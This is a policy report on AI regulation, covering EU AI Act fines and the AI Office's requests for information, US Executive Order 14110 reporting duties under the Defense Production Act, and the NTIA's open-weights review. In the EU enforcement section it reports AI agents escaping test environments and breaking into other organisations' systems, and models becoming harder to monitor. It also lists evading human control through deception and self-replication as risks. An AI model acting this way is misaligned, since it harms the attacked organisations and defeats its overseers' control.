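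Comparing the provision on fines with Article 93 helps the Commission more than it helps a provider. A provider could point out that Article 93 refers only to Articles 53 and 54 on measures to secure compliance. But the legislators named particular articles where they wanted a narrow power, and they did not do so in the provision on fines.

Fault would be harder to settle in practice. A company that planned a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP without telling anyone would struggle to deny negligence, but one that carefully estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP and unexpectedly passed the threshold would have a good defence if it notified the Commission within two weeks of finding out. The Commission must also consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, so the fine for notifying a few days late should be far smaller than the fine for never notifying.

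### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month, after AI models had attacked other organisations during tests that summer. In mid-July, an autonomous agent built on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the computer systems of three organisations during testing. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) describes both cases.

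The AI Office almost certainly sent its first requests for information on 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers and deals with companies that had to answer the requests. Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, gives 29 August, which is probably the date of the announcement, because it falls on the weekend when Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than thirty companies.

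By Virkkunen's count, the Commission sent requests about safety to about ten companies and requests about copyright and training data to about twenty. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests alone went to more than thirty, but this looks like the total for both kinds of request. The Commission did not publish the names of the recipients, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

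The safety questions covered the security of the models, evaluation by independent experts and monitoring after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how an external evaluation should work. Virkkunen has said that the Act obliges providers to use outside experts. Article 55 requires evaluations but does not specify that outsiders must carry them out, and the detailed expectations about external evaluators come from the Code. A provider that has not signed the Code could well dispute her description.

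Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". The title could mislead a recipient, because the Act has different rules for some AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Under those rules, according to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request but risks a fine if it answers with false information. By contrast, providers of general-purpose AI models must answer under Article 91, and Article 101 allows a fine if they don't.

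By early November all the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* in Diário de Notícias. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

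When reporters asked Virkkunen on 9 November what might come next, she answered that the first steps are always requests for information and that investigations are also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her answer suggests that the Commission was still gathering information, although some press reports had already described the EU as investigating both companies, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in mid-October. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or restricted a model by the end of November.

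Euronews also questioned whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and lawyers dispute how far it reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). An obvious defence for a company is the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a model reaches the market. That defence would be weaker if the company was already selling the same model in the EU when the incident happened. The Commission can also reply that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development.

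### Is the AI Office equipped for this?

Critics have two main complaints about the AI Office, that it has too few people and that it finds out about events too late.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. She concluded that these staff should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

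A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Touzet's figure is close to the size of the compliance team alone. A serious case would also need the safety team's technical knowledge, so a fairer estimate is that about 72 people are available. They also have other work, including the copyright requests and supervision of some AI systems. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

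The AI Office can also get outside help from the scientific panel, which can alert it to a risk, and from independent experts, who can carry out evaluations. Mätzler reports that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. Until those environments are ready, officials will probably depend more on companies' own results.

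The second complaint came from Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. He objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

Virkkunen's account largely supports him. She told reporters in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. More officials in Brussels would not solve that part of the problem, because companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

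The AI Office has also opened channels that do not depend on providers reporting on themselves: a complaints tool, a confidential whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. An employee could use the whistleblower tool to report that a training run had passed the threshold and the provider had not notified the Commission.

Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others. The letter argues that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. This applies to the notice, since the compute figure in it is the provider's own estimate. The AI Office can use Article 91 to request the records behind that figure, but it first needs a reason to doubt the figure. If a company never sends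 a notice, officials may not know there is a figure to check.

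## What did Executive Order 14110 require developers to report?

Executive Order 14110 called for companies to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights and what they found in safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report the cluster too. An EU notice can consist of one compute figure and an explanation of it, so the American order, as written, required much more. The government had put only part of the reporting requirement into practice when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

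Section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require the reports. Companies had no duty to report until the Commerce Department asked them to. That job went to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls and surveys industries that matter to national defence.

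### The reports about models

The duty covered companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one. They had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned the weights, who possessed them, and what protected them against theft
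- how the models had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make them safer.

Training runs and finished weights need separate protection because an intruder in a training run could tamper with the data and change how the model behaves, while an intruder who copies the weights gets the model itself. The weights may also be owned by one company and held by another, for example if a developer stores them on a cloud company's servers. The order asked for a separate report, written by the NTIA, on weights that anyone may download.

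The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had until late July 2024 to write guidance on red-team tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers:

- the model makes it easier for terrorists or other non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- it finds weaknesses in software and develops ways to exploit them
- it uses software or tools to influence real or virtual events
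- it copies or spreads itself.

The order required companies to report the results of their tests, but it did not require them to run any. A company that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon had no result to report. The EU's AI Act is stricter on this point, because Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them.

### Which models the order covered

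The order defined a dual-use foundation model as an AI model that:

- learns from broad data
- generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns from patterns in the data itself, for example by predicting the next word, and does not need people to label the examples
- contains at least tens of billions of parameters
- is useful in a wide range of contexts
- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or would do so after an easy modification.

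The definition gives three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barriers for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many kinds of target; and evading human control through deception. The words "such as" introduce the list, so a model with some other serious danger could also qualify.

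Since a company cannot test a model it has only planned, section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for the reports, and provided interim ones. These covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. Counting integer operations, which are calculations with whole numbers, stopped developers from avoiding the threshold by switching to them.

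The interim thresholds applied to "any model" above them and did not mention dangerous abilities. Under that wording, a company only had to add up its compute, not judge whether its model could help a terrorist.

The biological threshold doesn't fit the definition well. Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens of DNA as training data:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.05 × 10^23 operations

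This model is above the threshold, but it has too few parameters to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The order did not settle which test prevailed. The lower threshold would have had little effect if the parameter requirement also applied, so the better reading is probably that the company had to report the model.

The timing was similarly unclear. Companies had to report planned training, but the interim conditions covered a model that "was trained" above the threshold. A company could have argued that it did not have to report anything until training had used 10^26 operations, although that would have defeated the purpose of asking about plans.

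### The thresholds in numbers

The model in the EU example takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 36% of the American threshold of 10^26, so its developer would not have had to report it under the interim conditions. To pass the threshold, the developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

The order had a separate test for computing clusters, which are groups of machines that can work together on one task. A cluster counted if it met three conditions:

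- all the machines were in a single data centre
- the network between them carried more than 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) per second
- together, they had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The machines had to be "transitively connected", meaning that two machines counted as connected even if data between them had to pass through others. Any individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power, even if they did not train models themselves.

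The European Commission's figure for an H100 chip, 989 trillion operations per second, gives an idea of the size:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

Nvidia's later Blackwell chips are about two and a half times as fast as the H100, so around 40,000 of them would have met the test. The order also did not specify a numerical precision. The Commission's figure is based on 16-bit numbers, but an H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 H100s would have been enough at that precision.

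No cluster reaches its theoretical maximum for a whole training run. If it achieves 40% of that speed, the time it needs for 10^26 operations is:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A cluster that just met the test could therefore train a model that just reached the threshold in about a month. A company with only 30,000 H100s, running at the same 40%, could train that model in about 98 days, and would have had to report its model but not its hardware. The same was true of a company that spread its chips across several data centres, none of which reached 10^20 by itself.

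### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Section 4.2(c) directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would at least identify the customer and disclose the training run. If the customer had rented computers through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have to give the cloud company a report to pass on to the department.

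The interim test for these reports was harder to meet because the model had to both require more than 10^26 operations and be trained on a cluster of the size described above. A foreign customer who rented 30,000 H100s for 98 days would not have met it. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), the department had proposed a draft rule on cloud companies by the end of January 2024.

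### The survey of January 2024

To collect developers' reports, BIS used its power to survey industry under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on preparing American industry for national defence. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). BIS issued the survey on 26 January, two days before the order's deadline.

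On 29 January, the White House announced that developers of the most powerful systems now had to report information, particularly the results of safety tests, as well as any large computing clusters. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies needed to meet that bar (Carrier Management, 2024). The order, however, set no level of safety that a model had to reach before release.

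The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later called this exercise mandatory in its proposal for permanent rules, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), although it described it as a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). BIS also tells companies it has identified for its industry surveys that the law requires them to respond.

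### Who answered?

BIS reported in September 2024 that it had collected information through the survey, but it has not named the companies that answered or said how many there were. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* describes the first respondents as major AI developers and providers of computing power, without naming them.

In its account, BIS mentions only companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. A company with a large cluster but no plans to train a model may not have received the survey. That would leave a gap in the duty to report clusters, which the White House had presented as already in force.

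Secrecy is normal for this kind of survey. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. At a hearing in July 2024, Thea Kendler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export administration, called such surveys "highly confidential and bespoke" (Senate Banking Committee, *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security*, 2026).

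Two days before that hearing, Holmes filed a public records request for the companies' reports (*AI disclosures*, 2024). He asked for records from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any others that had reported. The names were plausible guesses, so they do not show which companies answered. He sent the request to NIST, although BIS had run the survey, and does not appear to have received any reports.

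*National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document supporting a request to continue its survey programme, lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the bureau's completed surveys. This is almost certainly the January 2024 survey. BIS typically finishes a report on a survey within 12 to 18 months, and combines the answers before publishing so that readers cannot identify individual companies. It does not appear to have published a combined report on this survey.

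### The proposed rule of September 2024

The order required information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. On 11 September 2024, BIS published a proposed rule that would have made the reporting regular, and gave the public until 11 October to comment. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) explains that the rule would have amended the existing regulations for BIS's industry surveys.

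Every three months, a company would have had to email BIS if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months. One was a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and the other was acquiring or developing a large cluster. The email would only have started the process. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, with these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notification of current and planned activities | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
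| Answers to BIS's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| Corrections to an incomplete notification or answer | 14 days after BIS points out the problem |
| Answers to any further questions that clarify the first answers | 7 days, unless BIS grants an extension |

Suppose a company decides on 1 February to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, starting on 1 June. It would notify BIS by 15 April, in an email covering its plans up to 15 October. If BIS sent its questions on 22 April, the company would have to answer by 22 May, ten days before training began. Under the EU rule, the same company would have to notify the Commission by 15 February, two months earlier, but BIS would have far more information about the model by the time training started.

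The fixed dates meant that a company could train and release a model before notifying BIS. A company that decided on 16 April to start training at once would not have had to notify BIS until 15 July. On a cluster of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40% of full speed, training would take about 35 days, so the company could finish in May and release the model in June. The EU's two-week limit would have required a notice by 30 April. Such a late decision would be unusual, because companies plan runs of this size well ahead.

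After its reportable work ended, a company would also have had to confirm each quarter, for the next seven quarters, that it had nothing new to report. A company that notified BIS in April and then did no more reportable work would have sent its last confirmation 21 months later.

### How the proposal differed from the order

BIS kept the order's main threshold but changed several other parts.

| Subject | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
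|---|---|---|
| Who reports on models | Companies developing dual-use foundation models, or showing that they intend to | Any American person or organisation, and anyone located in the US |
| General model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Biological model threshold | More than 10^23 operations | None, as BIS planned a separate survey |
| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No such condition |
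| Speed of its network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Speed of the cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Frequency | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, with plans for the next six months |

The faster network requirement in the revised cluster test would have excluded some clusters, but a company could no longer have avoided the test just by dividing its machines between buildings, if the links between them were fast enough. Chipmakers sometimes advertise speeds that assume the chip can skip calculations involving zeros, which typically doubles the figure. The words "without sparsity" exclude this increase, as does the H100 figure used above.

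The rule covered foreign branches of American companies, and it defined "company" to include universities and research centres. It applied whether or not the developer planned to sell or release the model. A laboratory training a model purely for research would have had to report to BIS, though it has a good case for not notifying the European Commission.

The proposed rule was less clear than the EU rule about how to add up compute. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning some months later. The total is above 10^26, which was enough to require reporting under the order's wording. But the proposed rule applied to a "training run" above the threshold, which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data. The developer could therefore have argued that these were two runs, each below the threshold. BIS also did not say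 whether compute used to generate synthetic training data counted.

BIS's questions would have had to cover the same subjects as the order, except for the location and power of clusters. BIS could still have asked about those, because the list of required subjects was not exhaustive. The list also included a broad category for anything else about the safety and reliability of the models or about risks to national security. In the Federal Register notice, BIS attributed this category to section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, but that section does not contain it.

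### Expected burden and penalties

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It also said the compute threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". The rule might therefore have covered few finished models at first, with much of its early value coming from reports on plans and clusters. BIS expected the number of companies to grow, although it could raise the thresholds to limit this.

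It estimated that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the work. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarter. An ordinary BIS survey takes a company 11 hours on average, so this one would have been unusually demanding. It would still have been a small burden for a company that could afford 100,000 advanced chips.

The proposed rule had no penalty of its own and relied on the Defense Production Act, which makes it a crime to wilfully withhold information that the government requires under the Act's survey powers. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The fine would be negligible for a large AI company, whereas the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The possibility of prison might have been a stronger deterrent for the executives responsible for the answers.

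### Which parts took effect

Companies that received the January 2024 survey had a legal duty to answer it. It is the only demand for reports that BIS is known to have made under section 4.2(a), so the "ongoing" duty to report may have meant answering only one survey. The new rule would have required companies that completed the survey to report changes, but BIS had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order. No company had to send a quarterly notification or meet the 30-day deadline, and the revised cluster test never applied.

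BIS does not appear to have conducted the separate survey of biological models either. Unless the January survey asked about these models, the 10^23 threshold may never have led to any reports.

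## Was that reporting duty lawful and useful, and what ended it?

The reporting duty was probably lawful, although no court appears to have ruled on it. Its usefulness is harder to judge, because the government has kept the companies' answers secret and no decision is publicly known to have been based on them. President Trump ended the duty by revoking Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

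### What the Defense Production Act allows

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act for the power to demand reports. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure industry could supply the armed forces. The original Act had seven titles, which included powers to requisition property and control prices and wages. Congress let four of the titles expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

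The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain:

- Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work.
- Title III lets him offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production.
- Title VII contains definitions and general powers.

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. He can do so by regulation, subpoena or other means, and can have officials inspect a company's records and premises. The section expressly covers studies of how well American industry can support the national defence. An earlier order, Executive Order 13603, delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

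The Defense Production Act defines "national defense" broadly, to include energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress has expanded the definition several times. A model that could help someone attack the electricity grid therefore concerns national defense under the Act, even if the military never uses the model.

BIS has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of a particular industry, each leading to a report. It had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994, according to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock's (2024) analysis for the Institute for Law & AI. The January 2024 survey followed this pattern, but the proposed rule would have required companies to keep reporting indefinitely and allowed BIS to change its questions as the technology changed.

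### Why BIS said it needed the reports

BIS had to show that information about AI models would help it judge whether industry could support the national defence. It argued in the Federal Register that dual-use foundation models could improve products that already use AI, such as aircraft, satellites and software that detects cyberattacks. It added that other countries are also building such models into their defences, so American manufacturers will need them to compete. BIS concluded that the government should know which models American companies can supply and whether those models are reliable.

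BIS connected each kind of information to something the government might do with it.

| Subject | What BIS wanted to know | What the government could do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | How many companies were developing these models, planning to, or had the hardware to do so | Encourage companies to develop more models, or particular kinds |
| Reliability | How companies trained their models to respond to different inputs, and how they tested them | Decide where defence manufacturers could safely use a model |
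| Security | How companies protected their models against cyberattack | Decide which models were secure enough for defence products |
| Misuse | Which dangerous capabilities companies had found | Invest in countermeasures, or make sure that companies had safeguards against theft and misuse |

The questions about supply fit the Act easily, because they resemble what BIS would ask a maker of steel or semiconductors. The questions about reliability and security fit fairly well too, since a manufacturer needs to know whether a component works and whether an enemy can disable it.

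Asking companies about misuse is harder to justify as a question about industrial supply. A test of whether a chatbot can help a terrorist make a biological weapon reveals little about how many useful models American companies can produce. BIS replied that the defence industry had to prepare for enemies who use such models. BIS could also point out that the Act's definition mentions homeland security, which is probably the stronger argument.

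### Is the Act only for emergencies?

Critics argued that the Biden administration was misusing a law about military supply to regulate technology. Several prominent Republican politicians called the reporting duty unlawful in the months after Biden signed the order. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued in its comment on the proposed rule that the Act is an "emergency" statute. According to Bullock's summary, the group argued that the government should not use the Act in normal times for purposes not directly connected to the defence industry.

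This concern predates the dispute about AI. When President George H.W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues more broadly that presidents of both parties have turned a tool for wartime mobilisation into a general means of intervening in the economy.

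The emergency argument is a weak reading of the law. Section 705 does not mention an emergency, and Title I, which can force a company to put government orders first, does not require a declared one. A bill now before Congress, the DPA Modernization Act, would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, and its sponsors would hardly need to add that limit if the DPA already contained it. The Congressional Research Service does not mention a similar limit in the bill on the Section 705 power to collect information.

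Bullock also points to past uses of the Act that had little to do with weapons. Presidents used it to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001, and to stop Chinese companies from buying stakes in American semiconductor firms. These examples show how broadly presidents have understood national defence, but neither involved a demand for information. The semiconductor example is especially weak because the government generally treats its reviews of foreign investment as separate from the rest of the Act.

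The wording of section 705 is better evidence. Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, predicted in 2021 that using the section to question AI companies would be controversial, but he called it "clearly written" and the authority it gives "strong". Bullock agrees and adds that nothing in the Act rules out a continuous survey. He concludes that critics had a reasonable policy argument but a much weaker legal one.

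### Did Congress need to pass a new law?

Another objection was that Congress should decide whether to regulate a new technology. BIS could answer that Congress had already decided by writing section 705 and repeatedly renewing the Act. But Congress could not have had AI models in mind in 1950, and the Supreme Court has sometimes demanded clearer authorisation when an agency used an old statute to claim a sweeping new power.

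The reporting duty was a fairly modest use of power because it did not let BIS block a model or set a safety standard, and that would have helped BIS in court. A judge might have objected more to particular questions than to the duty as a whole. The proposed rule let BIS ask about anything related to the models' safety and reliability, and a company could have argued that some of those questions had nothing to do with the Act.

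A court case was unlikely because the people who objected most did not have to report. According to Bullock, the challenger would probably have had to be an AI company covered by the rule. None of these companies had expressed a fundamental objection to mandatory reporting, perhaps because the leading ones had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. He thought a new law from Congress would be ideal, but expected BIS to manage without one.

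### What the AI companies asked for

In their comments on the proposed rule, Anthropic and OpenAI asked BIS for changes but did not oppose mandatory reporting in principle. Their requests concerned the burden of reporting, the security of their information and how the government would use it.

Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of every quarter, and to have more time to answer questions. Reporting twice a year would have meant less paperwork, but a company that decided on a training run just after one deadline could have waited almost six months to report it, instead of almost three.

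BIS estimated that reporting would take each company hundreds of hours a year. Bullock describes the rule as requiring little more than an email or two every few months, which is true of the quarterly notification but not of the detailed questions that would have followed it.

Anthropic also asked BIS to handle the answers securely. BIS had called the information "extremely sensitive" in the Federal Register and asked for advice on how to store it. A report on how a company protects its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them, and BIS would have held such reports from every leading American developer in one place.

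The Act makes most of this information confidential, with a maximum fine of $10,000 for breaking that rule. The rule might deter an official from leaking a report, but it would not stop a foreign intelligence service from hacking into the bureau. Good security at BIS could have reduced this risk but not removed it. The Congressional Research Service has since raised a similar concern about the 2026 voluntary scheme.

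OpenAI wanted BIS to ask only for standardised information relevant to national security, and to use the answers solely to ensure and verify "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". BIS also administers export controls, so this limit would presumably have stopped it from using a company's answers to decide which models or chips to control. That would reassure companies but deprive the government of one of the more obvious uses of the reports.

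### What could officials learn from the reports?

Under a voluntary commitment, a company decides what to share and when. Bullock's main argument for mandatory reports is that BIS could choose the questions and require companies to answer them. For example, BIS could ask all developers how they protect their model weights and learn that one is far behind the others. If each company wrote its own account, the one with the worst security could leave the subject out.

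A mandatory rule also applies to companies that have made no voluntary commitments. Without one, a new company that had no agreement with the government could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and not tell officials. The proposed rule would have required the company to declare the run in its next quarterly notification.

Bullock also expected BIS to get better at this work with practice. Officials have to learn which information matters and what it means, and they could do so by questioning the same companies every few months. A single survey gave them much less chance to learn.

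The reporting duty would have been less useful where companies already cooperated, because the government would have received some of the same facts without it. Those companies' willingness to share information did make the duty easier to accept. The order did not require any tests, so mandatory reports could not reveal to BIS dangers that a company had never tested for.

### Did any decision rest on them?

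No government decision is publicly known to have relied on the reports. BIS said they would help the government decide whether to support AI development or invest in countermeasures, but it does not appear to have explained how it used the answers to the January 2024 survey.

The agency's notice in the Federal Register more than seven months later contains little evidence that the agency learned much from the survey. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, a wide range given that it had already questioned the companies it had identified as relevant. It cited a public list of large models kept by Epoch AI to support its claim that hardly any models in use had passed the compute threshold.

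The survey may still have been useful. BIS may have given a vague range to protect the companies' answers, and cited a public source because it could not cite a confidential one. Officials may also have used the reports in decisions they did not make public. Confidentiality encouraged companies to answer frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the answers were worth collecting.

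### How the duty ended

In October 2024, the week before voters elected a new president, Bullock wrote that the reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration decided to abandon them. He also thought BIS would probably adopt an amended version of its rule soon.

BIS did not finish the rule in the 101 days between the end of the comment period and Trump's inauguration. On 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which revoked many Biden-era orders, including Executive Order 14110, then less than 15 months old. The Commerce Department no longer had an instruction to require reports from AI developers.

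Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have already done under it. A regulation, for example, normally stays in force until the agency repeals it. So three days after revoking the order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review the actions agencies had taken under it. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI.

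For the reporting duty, the review had little left to undo:

- **The survey.** BIS had already finished it, so companies had no further questions to answer.
- **The data.** BIS does not appear to have said whether it kept the answers, used them or destroyed them. The revocation did not change the Act's confidentiality rule, so any answers it still holds should remain secret.
- **The proposed rule.** BIS does not appear to have adopted it or formally withdrawn it. A proposed rule has no legal force, so companies can ignore it in either case.

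If BIS had adopted the rule before January 2025, ending the duty would have taken longer. The new administration would normally have had to propose a repeal, invite comments and give reasons that could hold up in court. It could still have weakened the rule immediately by not sending companies questions, since they would have had to file detailed reports only when BIS asked.

An act of Congress would have protected the duty much better, because a president cannot repeal a statute. The EU's notification duty has similar protection, since the Commission cannot remove it from the AI Act without the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. A duty that rests only on an executive order lasts only while the president wants to keep it, so AI companies have less reason to build a permanent reporting system that an election could make unnecessary.

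### Could a president use the power again?

Trump revoked the instruction to collect reports on AI but left the power in section 705 in place. Executive Order 13603, which delegates that power to the Commerce Department, also remains in use. A future president could order new reports, and the department could probably send out another survey without an order. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in 2023, and the first survey followed 88 days later, in 2024.

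The current administration does not object to the Defense Production Act itself. On 22 October 2026 Trump used it to allow financial support for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. BIS also still surveys industry. In November it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 organisations on obstacles to additive manufacturing, which includes 3D printing (Newsroom America). For AI models, the administration has chosen a voluntary scheme instead.

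Section 705 itself could expire, because Congress has passed most of the Act only for limited periods. It has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few sections that do not expire, and section 705 is not among them.

Most of the Act lapsed in October and November 2025, before Congress renewed it. If the proposed rule had been in force, companies would have had to notify BIS on 15 October, during the lapse. They could have argued that BIS had no power to require it.

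Trump signed the latest extension in early September 2026 as part of a temporary spending law, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft text, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), extended the Act only until 11 December. As that date approached, Congress had not yet agreed on the year's spending totals, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports.

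The DPA Modernization Act would extend the power until September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also create a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defence. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The bill would not bring back the reports on AI models. It would strengthen the power Biden used to require them, but the next president could still choose whether to use it.

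## Why did the NTIA advise monitoring open weights instead of restricting them?

The NTIA advised monitoring because, in July 2024, it could not tell from the available evidence whether open-weight models did more harm than good. It did not rule out restrictions, and it proposed a procedure for deciding when the government should consider them. The procedure relied heavily on testing closed models to see what open-weight models would soon be able to do.

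### What the order asked for

Section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110 dealt with dual-use foundation models with "widely available" weights. The White House thought these models could substantially benefit innovation but also posed substantial security risks, because users can remove the safeguards. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to consult the public and report to the president. The consultation had to cover the dangers of people altering the models, the benefits for research, and possible voluntary, regulatory and international measures.

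The job went to the NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. It published a request for comment on 26 February 2024, received 332 responses and held two public events. Commenters included Google, OpenAI, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. The agency published its conclusions on 30 July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

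### Marginal risk

The NTIA did not try to measure the total danger from open-weight models. It looked at their marginal risk, which is the danger they add to what already exists. To count as marginal, a risk had to meet three conditions:

- It is greater with open weights than with a comparable closed model.
- It is greater with a dual-use foundation model than with other technology, such as a search engine or a smaller AI model.
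- It comes from future releases, and goes beyond the risk from weights that people can already download.

The agency applied the same conditions to benefits. It included the third condition because a new restriction works best on models whose weights are not yet public.

Suppose 1,000 people want to break into a company's network. With search engines and ordinary hacking tools, 50 of them could do it. The best closed model would raise that to 70, and the open-weight models already on the internet would raise it to 75. If a developer published a new model that raised the number to 80, the marginal risk would be five more successful attackers, even though 80 people could use the model to break in. If it raised the number to 300, the marginal risk would be 225 more attackers.

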